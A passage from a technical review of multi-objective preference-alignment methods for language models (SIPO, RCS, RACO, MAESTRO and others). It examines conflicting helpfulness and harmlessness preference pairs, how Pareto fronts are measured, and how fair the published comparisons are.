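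The argument explains why the method selects many conflicting pairs on PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback (29% to 44% of its selections) and HelpSteer (58% to 80%), but it doesn't prove that these pairs are useful. At $q = 0.55$, the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients are equal and opposite, so they cancel at equal weights. This is the soft-label target again, where each attribute still has a nonzero gradient but no change to the model would lower the combined loss on that pair.

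OGC-DPO can avoid some of this cancellation because it does not have to label a pair on both attributes. Its two active-learning competitors, ActiveDPO and APO, label every selected pair on all attributes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both led to lower average rewards than selecting single-attribute questions at random, for all three models. This is consistent with opposing labels on the same pair wasting part of the labeling budget. But random selection also covers nearly twice as many different pairs with the same number of labels, which alone could explain the result.

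#### How far the result generalises

The drop in reward from excluding conflicting pairs was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, and smaller on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer.

There are several reasons for caution. The same reward models supplied all the labels and scored the results. The trainer used the method from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, which is built for conflicting gradients, and ordinary loss weighting might make worse use of the same conflicts. The budget was also small, at 1,800 labels, and choosing the most informative questions matters more under a small budget than with a large, fully labeled dataset.

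The labels for UltraFeedback and HelpSteer are another problem, because the method draws each label at random, using the Bradley-Terry probability for the raw difference in reward. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the scores often differ by several points, so most labels are nearly certain. On the other two datasets, scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, so the labels are close to coin flips. In one of the paper's HelpSteer examples, the better answer leads by about 0.02 on helpfulness, which gives it a 50.5% chance of being labeled the better one. Even a correct answer to "Which one is clothing, banana or cabbage?" would beat "Banana is clothing" only 66% of the time on instruction-following. This may be why OGC-DPO had such a small advantage over random selection on these datasets. On UltraFeedback, for example, Qwen3.5-9B scored 80.0 out of 100 with OGC-DPO and 79.7 with random selection. The PKU-SafeRLHF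 results are therefore more convincing.

They also concern a single model trained with equal weights. They suggest that conflicting pairs can help a model reach a good compromise, but they do not test whether users could steer it.

### Why fronts can still rise when conflicts are removed

A simple model of DPO soups resolves much of the apparent contradiction between these results and the experiment in which Li and colleagues replaced conflicting pairs with consistent ones and got higher fronts.

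Suppose training on a pair gives each attribute's model a margin of 1 for the response that attribute prefers, and has no effect on other pairs. Let $c$ be the share of conflicting pairs. The averaged model has a margin of 1 on every consistent pair. On a conflicting pair, it has a margin of $w_1 - w_2$ for the response that attribute 1 prefers. Averaged over all pairs, the margins in favour of the two attributes' labels are

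$$\text{attribute 1: } (1-c) + c(w_1 - w_2), \qquad \text{attribute 2: } (1-c) - c(w_1 - w_2).$$

| Conflicting pairs | Both attributes, equal weights | Range for each attribute across all weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 only |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.4 | −0.2 to 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | −0.8 to 1.0 |

Consistent pairs raise the Pareto front and conflicting pairs lengthen it, so replacing conflicting pairs with consistent ones makes the front higher and shorter when the total number of pairs is fixed, as Li and colleagues found. The consistent pairs' identical labels across attributes are enough to explain the shorter fronts, although Li and colleagues conjectured that having fewer conflicts made the data less varied.

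In this model, deleting conflicting pairs without replacing them shrinks the front to its midpoint but does not raise it. If a filter removes the 600 conflicting pairs from a set of 1,000, the other 400 still contribute 0.4 per original pair on both attributes at every weight. The unfiltered soup achieves the same result at equal weights. To raise the front, developers have to add consistent pairs, as RCS does.

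This simplified model leaves out a lot. It predicts that a model trained on a single attribute does equally well however many pairs conflict, so the ends of the Pareto front should be far from the starting model even when 90% of pairs conflict. But Li and colleagues found that the whole front was close to the starting model. In real training, learning from one pair also affects how the model handles others, and noisy labels may have worsened the results further.

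It also assumes that all pairs are equally informative, and this is where OGC-DPO differs most. Vu and colleagues also replaced conflicting pairs with consistent ones, but the replacements were less informative by their method's criterion. A consistent pair adds little to training if the model already prefers the right response. The pairs in Li and colleagues' experiment came from a fixed dataset with labels on both attributes and had not been selected for informativeness. Both findings can therefore be true, because the best conflicting pairs may be more useful than the consistent pairs left over even if the average consistent pair is more useful than the average conflicting one.

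### Are the conflicts mostly labelling errors?

A defender of filtering could argue that most recorded conflicts are mistakes, so removing them loses little information. Zhang and colleagues took roughly this view of UltraFeedback. Tsoi and Dönmez instead treat disagreement as a signal to measure, citing researchers who argue that variation between human annotators is more than noise.

If roughly 67% of BeaverTails pairs truly conflict, as estimated earlier, then under the same assumptions about labelling errors, 76% of the recorded conflicts are real. About 56% of the pairs that look consistent also conflict, and the filter keeps each of these with a label that is wrong for one attribute. If each label were the majority vote of three workers, that 56% would fall to 44%. Noise is therefore a better reason to collect more labels than to filter the existing ones.

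When graded scores are available, the size of the conflict helps to separate real trade-offs from trivial ones. Vu and colleagues give these examples of conflicting pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, scored by reward models:

| Difference between the responses | Lead in helpfulness | Lead in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a senator's supposed home address, against a refusal | +10.09 | −45.38 |
| Refuses to help with phishing but offers a legitimate alternative, against a bare refusal | +16.87 | −6.19 |
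| Two refusals with the same ending | −0.25 | +2.69 |
| Two bare refusals in different words | +1.98 | −2.62 |

Vu and colleagues call the first two conflicts informative and the last two uninformative. A dominance filter discards all four. A rule that discards a conflict only when neither response leads by more than 3 points on any attribute would keep the informative ones. Discarding the phishing pair matters because most people would probably want a model to learn the more helpful refusal, even though it scores slightly lower on harmlessness. The examples are hand-picked, though, and the paper doesn't report how common each kind of conflict is.

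A high rate of conflict doesn't guarantee a trade-off that a model can use. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) studied steerable models on dialogue and summarisation. In dialogue, the two reward models tended to disagree, and improving one attribute usually worsened the other. In summarisation, one pair of reward models ranked responses almost independently, so nearly half of all comparisons conflicted. Yet the steerable model gave nearly identical responses at every weight. Training a separate model for each weight vector with reinforcement learning gave results that varied only slightly across weights, so there was little trade-off here for a filter to erase.

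## How do the resulting models compare on Pareto fronts?

In their developers' tests, SIPO and RCS both produce better models than training on the original pairs. SIPO's developers compared whole fronts, but those of RCS compared their method with others at only one weighting. Methods that keep the conflicting pairs and change the training algorithm have also produced better fronts. RACO is the best documented of these methods. None of the papers on SIPO, RCS and RACO tests its method against the other two.

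### Measuring a front

To plot a front, researchers choose several weight vectors, produce a model or a decoding setting for each, and have it answer the same test prompts. They score the answers on every attribute and plot the averages as one point per weight vector. Here are two invented fronts, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second:

| Weight on helpfulness | Long front | Short front |
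|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2, 9) | (6, 8) |
| 0.5 | (6, 6) | (7, 7) |
| 0.9 | (9, 2) | (8, 6) |

The short front is higher in the middle, but its scores vary by only 2 points on each attribute, compared with 7 for the long front. Someone who gives helpfulness a weight between 0.2 and 0.8 does better with the short front. Outside that range, the ends of the long front are better.

Hypervolume combines a front's height and range in one number. With two attributes, it is the area of the region that the front dominates, bounded below by a chosen reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), the short front has the larger hypervolume, 61 to 48. At (−10, −10), the long front has the larger one, 328 to 321, because extreme scores add more area when the reference point is farther away. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so a hypervolume means little unless the researchers fix a sensible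 reference point in advance.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* also measures the weighted score at the weights a user requests and the lowest weighted score across all weightings. In this example, both fronts have an average weighted score of 7.5, but the lowest is 6 for the long front and 7 for the short one.

Comparing two fronts at a single point is not enough to show which is better. The short front's (7, 7) dominates the long front's (6, 6), so the short front would clearly win a test at equal weights, even though some users would prefer the long front's (9, 2). Averaging the two attributes has the same flaw because it weights them equally. It also assumes that a one-point gain is worth the same on both scales.

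### SIPO's fronts

Li and colleagues compared SIPO with four other methods at six weight vectors. SIPO trains on rewritten responses meant to beat both original responses in a conflicting pair. The models started from LLaMA-2-7B and answered 500 test questions from BeaverTails and 188 from HelpSteer. Public reward models scored the answers.

SIPO had the highest front on both datasets. MOD came second and MODPO generally third, ahead of DPO soups and loss weighting. The comparison with MOD is the most informative, because SIPO also uses MOD to generate its answers. Much of SIPO's lead over MODPO could therefore come from this decoding method rather than the new training pairs. But the new pairs also help without MOD. When Li and colleagues averaged the parameters of SIPO's models instead, the front was still well above that of ordinary DPO soups on both datasets.

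The paper's introduction reports average improvements on BeaverTails of 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness, but its results section describes the improvement as mostly in helpfulness. A different reward model scores each attribute, so 2.1 points of helpfulness may be a bigger improvement than 3.0 points of harmlessness, which could explain the discrepancy. On HelpSteer, both correctness and verbosity improved.

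A gain in helpfulness is surprising because SIPO's new BeaverTails responses were less helpful on average than the more helpful response in each original pair. Training on them could still make the model more helpful if they are better than what it usually writes.

SIPO's lead over MOD was larger on BeaverTails than on HelpSteer. Li and colleagues suggest this is because BeaverTails has more conflicts for SIPO to resolve. The amount of data could also explain the difference, since SIPO had 2,102 new responses for BeaverTails and only 369 for HelpSteer.

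### RCS at a single weighting

Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-3 on helpfulness and harmlessness together, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback. The comparison included two methods that, like RCS, learn from newly sampled responses but do not filter for dominance:

- MO-ODPO writes the desired weights into the prompt, samples responses during training and prefers the one with the higher weighted reward.
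- GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which Xu and colleagues ran on the weighted average of the rewards.

The "average gap" row is the rule described earlier, which amounts to RCS without the dominance condition.

| Method | New responses | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | No | 56.15 | 71.05 |
| DPO soups | No | 60.38 | 67.32 |
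| MOD | No | 67.30 | 68.32 |
| MODPO | No | 69.42 | 75.03 |
| GRPO | Yes | 90.19 | 74.03 |
| Average gap | Yes | 94.03 | 70.06 |
| MO-ODPO | Yes | 95.00 | 69.06 |
| RCS | Yes | 96.34 | 77.01 |

RCS had the best score on both attributes. But all four methods that sampled new responses reached a harmless rate above 90%, and no other method reached 70%. Sampling new responses and scoring them with a reward model therefore seems to account for most of the improvement in harmlessness.

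The abstract reports that RCS improved the average of the two scores by 23.07 points over the original pairs. The average-gap data, which had no dominance condition, produced 18.4 of those points. Adding the condition raised the harmless rate by another 2.3 points and helpfulness by 7.0.

The harmless rates may understate what the condition contributes, because AdvBench leaves little room for improvement above 94%. On WildJailbreak, a harder safety test, RCS reached 66.5%, MO-ODPO 59.9% and the average-gap model 53.5%.

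RCS also did best on both attributes when Xu and colleagues trained only on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, with 98.07% harmless and 62.36% helpful. MO-ODPO came second with 96.73% and 58.87%. When they started from Mistral-7B, RCS was much more helpful than MO-ODPO (78.88% versus 70.18%) but slightly less harmless (95.76% versus 96.15%), so neither model dominated the other.

When truthfulness was added, MODPO fell almost to the level of the untrained model, at 48.84% harmless, 60.37% helpful and 55.78% truthful. RCS scored 92.30%, 74.90% and 68.89% on the same measures, and MO-ODPO again came closest to it among the published methods.

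It is unclear how well these results represent MODPO. According to one appendix, every method except SPO used equal weights, but according to another, MODPO gave a weight of 0.9 to the attribute being learned. If that attribute was helpfulness, MODPO's low harmless rate partly reflects this weighting.

Even if all the weights were equal, these results show only that RCS at equal weights dominates one model from each of the other methods; they don't compare fronts. MO-ODPO accepts new weights in the prompt without retraining, so plotting its front would have taken fairly little compute, but Xu and colleagues report only one point for it.

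### What the RCS weight sweep shows

Xu and colleagues did vary the weights for RCS itself, in the three-point sweep described earlier. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.5 increased helpfulness by 6.0 points and reduced harmlessness by 1.2. Raising it again to 0.8 increased helpfulness by only 1.7 points and reduced harmlessness by another 2.5. As expected on a Pareto front, each additional point of helpfulness came with a larger loss of harmlessness.

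However, the differences between neighboring weights are small compared with the likely error. AdvBench contains 520 requests, so the harmless rates at the first two weights differ by only six answers. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so a win rate near 78% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, nearly as large as the last gain in helpfulness. The sweep is good evidence that the weights affect the model in the intended direction, but weak evidence about the exact shape of the front.

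It also leaves out the ends of the front, where only one attribute counts. The dominance condition probably restricts the range there, because even with all the weight on helpfulness, RCS can't select a pair in which the more helpful response is slightly less safe. It is unknown whether the resulting front is shorter than those of other methods, because Xu and colleagues did not vary the weights for any of them.

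Hypervolume would be a poor measure of this range. With the untrained model's scores as the reference point, the equal-weight model alone covers 93% of the hypervolume of all three RCS models, so a method that ignored the weights could score almost as well.

### The RCS baseline in STAGE

Tong and colleagues compared STAGE, their method of introducing attributes one at a time, with the adapted version of RCS described earlier. That version did not filter its pairs for dominance, so its scores are weak evidence of how RCS itself performs.

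The table gives the average of 16 benchmark scores, with GPT-5 as the judge. "Combined-reward PPO" is reinforcement learning on a single quality score based on all 15 attributes.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.78 | 52.38 |
| RCS, adapted | 38.58 | 57.01 |
| Combined-reward PPO | 39.32 | 57.59 |
| STAGE | 44.81 | 62.93 |

The adapted RCS baseline improved both models but finished slightly behind PPO and well behind STAGE.

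Tong and colleagues did not vary the weights, so there are no Pareto fronts to compare, and the average scores can be misleading. On Qwen3-0.6B, the adapted RCS model beat STAGE on 9 of the 16 benchmark scores, even though its average was 6.2 points lower. Most of STAGE's lead came from two scores on OR-Bench, which tests for excessive refusal. Without those two, the lead shrinks to 0.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7 on Llama-3-8B. STAGE is still the better choice for someone who cares a lot about unnecessary refusals, but many other users would have little reason to prefer it.

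### Keeping the conflicts and changing the optimiser

RACO, the method from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, trains on all the pairs and changes how the attributes' gradients combine. It adapts an older method called conflict-averse gradient descent, or CAGrad. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the DPO gradient $g_i$ for each attribute on a batch of pairs.
2. Add the gradients using the user's weights, $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$. Loss weighting would stop here and follow $g_0$.
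3. Find non-negative coefficients $p_i$ that sum to one and minimise $G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\lVert G_p\rVert$, where $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$. This tends to favor the attributes that $g_0$ serves worst.
4. Reduce any $p_i$ that is larger than the user's weight $w_i$ to $w_i$, and recompute the mixture as $\tilde G_p$.
5. Move the model against the corrected gradient

$$G_0 = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{\tilde G_p}{\lVert \tilde G_p\rVert}.$$

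The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. In the earlier example, with gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-3, 1)$ and equal weights, $g_0 = (-1, 0.5)$ raises the first loss. With $c = 0.4$, the value RACO uses for the Qwen and Llama instruction-tuned models, step 3 puts all the weight on the first attribute, and the corrected gradient is $(-0.55, 0.5)$. The first loss still rises, but 55% as fast as before, and the second falls 62% as fast. Both losses would fall only if $c$ exceeded 0.89.

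#### Why RACO limits the correction

Step 4, which RACO adds to CAGrad, prevents the correction from favoring an attribute that the user cares little about. The paper illustrates this with weights of 0.05 and 0.95 and two prompts on which the attributes always conflict.

| Method, after 100 steps | Loss on attribute 1 | Loss on attribute 2 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
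| Loss weighting | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

RACO follows the user's weights better than CAGrad does, but loss weighting achieves the lowest weighted loss. None of the three trained models dominates another, because any model that does better on attribute 2 does worse on attribute 1. When every pair conflicts, changing the optimiser changes the model's position on the trade-off but does not remove the trade-off.

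The paper's convergence theorem doesn't show that RACO reaches a better front either. It proves that training approaches points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, so no small change to the model can lower every attribute's loss at once. Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss approaches the same kind of point under the same assumptions, so any advantage must come from which of these points RACO reaches or how far it gets in limited training. The theorem also assumes full-batch gradients, although RACO trains on small batches.

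#### RACO's results on summaries

The first experiment used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People had labelled the summaries' quality, and the shorter summary in each pair counted as the more concise. In 60% of the pairs, the higher-quality summary was the longer one. For both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, RACO had a higher Pareto front than loss weighting and AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. At unequal weights, loss weighting and AMoPO generally improved the more important attribute but worsened the other, while RACO improved both.

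This front does not plot scores of generated summaries. For each attribute, it plots the average of $\sigma(z)$ over 2,000 held-out pairs, where $z$ is how much higher the model's log-probability is for the summary that the attribute prefers. On a conflicting pair, the two attributes' values always add up to one, since

$$\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1.$$

A gain on one attribute therefore cancels a loss on the other. Both averages can rise only if the model does better on the consistent pairs, which a dominance filter would keep. RACO's advantage in this test thus comes from learning those pairs better, or from not unlearning them. Loss weighting on the consistent 40% alone would have been a useful baseline, but the paper doesn't include it.

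A second experiment scored generated summaries for quality and faithfulness to the original post. RACO again had the better front with both models, especially at very unequal weights.

#### RACO's results on safety

On BeaverTails, RACO generally balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods with Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B models. But when harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO was much more helpful than the other methods and slightly less harmless, so its front wasn't higher everywhere.

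GPT-5.1 also compared the answers directly and was told to put harmlessness first. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons across four models and two competing methods. At equal weights it won 47% to 71%, and at a helpfulness weight of 0.2 its win rate fell as low as 43%. The percentages are consistent with about 166 comparisons each, so win rates between roughly 42% and 58% are hard to distinguish from a tie.

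Loss weighting is the right baseline for testing RACO's optimiser, because both methods use the same pairs and differ only in how they combine gradients. The comparison isn't quite even, since RACO's developers tuned $c$ separately for each group of models, and loss weighting has no equivalent setting.

*OrthAlign* (2025) tries to avoid interference by restricting the updates for different attributes to orthogonal directions in the model's parameters. This can't resolve the conflict within an individual pair, because the two attributes' gradients lie along the same line. If the updates for one attribute use that direction, the updates for the other can't, so the model learns nothing about the second attribute from that pair. The method can help only where the attributes' gradients differ across many pairs.

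### When a short front is the right answer

MAESTRO, the steerable model from *Which Preferences to Train On?*, takes the weights as an instruction, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful". It is trained with reinforcement learning on the weighted rewards, so it needs no preference pairs. During training, an adversary raises the frequency of the weights on which the model currently performs worst.

The paper compares fronts more thoroughly than the other papers do, using 11 weight vectors, four metrics and five random seeds. MAESTRO had the largest hypervolume on all three attribute pairs for which the paper reports this metric. Training MAESTRO on BeaverTails took 9 GPU-hours, compared with 19 for averaging single-attribute models and 102 for training a separate model at each weight.

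The summarisation results matter most for interpreting a short front. In that task, the two reward models ranked responses almost independently. Many points in the sweep were dominated by others, so changing the weights often made the model worse on both attributes instead of trading one for the other.

Unrelated attributes still conflict on about half of all pairs. But if responses can score high on both, a good model can do well on both with little trade-off. The length of a front therefore depends on how the best attainable responses score on the two attributes, which can't be inferred from the share of conflicting pairs.

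This affects how to judge the shorter fronts that Li and colleagues found when they removed conflicts. A short front is a fault only if better responses exist beyond its ends. Checking this requires comparing the front with models trained separately at extreme weights, as in the MAESTRO experiments.

### How fair are the comparisons?

The methods often differed in how much data or training they used. RCS could select from about 160,000 new responses, eight for each of about 20,000 prompts, that MODPO, MOD and DPO soups did not use. SIPO had a second round of training that MOD did not. These differences are part of how the methods work, but they make it hard to attribute the results to the absence of conflicts. MO-ODPO, GRPO and the average-gap data are fairer comparisons for RCS because they also use new responses.

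The comparison also depends on which model scores the answers. Li and colleagues scored the BeaverTails answers with reward models from the group that built the dataset, so training and evaluation may share the same biases. Xu and colleagues used a stronger design, selecting pairs with one reward model, ArmoRM, and evaluating with GPT-4o and Llama-Guard. When the MAESTRO researchers rescored existing answers with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front of Rewards-in-Context, a method that writes target rewards into the prompt, collapsed.

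All the trained models were small, with 0.6 billion to about 8 billion parameters. SIPO and RACO handled two attributes at a time, and RCS handled up to four. Larger models might write responses that score well on every attribute more often, which could make conflicts easier to resolve, but these experiments didn't test that.

The shared baselines also can't replace a direct comparison of SIPO, RCS and RACO. Xu and colleagues cite SIPO as concurrent work without testing it, and RACO's developers compared it only with AMoPO and loss weighting. SIPO and RCS were both compared with MODPO and MOD, but MOD had the better front in Li and colleagues' experiments, while MODPO beat MOD on both attributes in Xu and colleagues' two-attribute test with LLaMA-3. If the ranking of the baselines depends this much on the models, data and weights, SIPO's lead over them in one paper can't be compared with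 RCS's lead in another.
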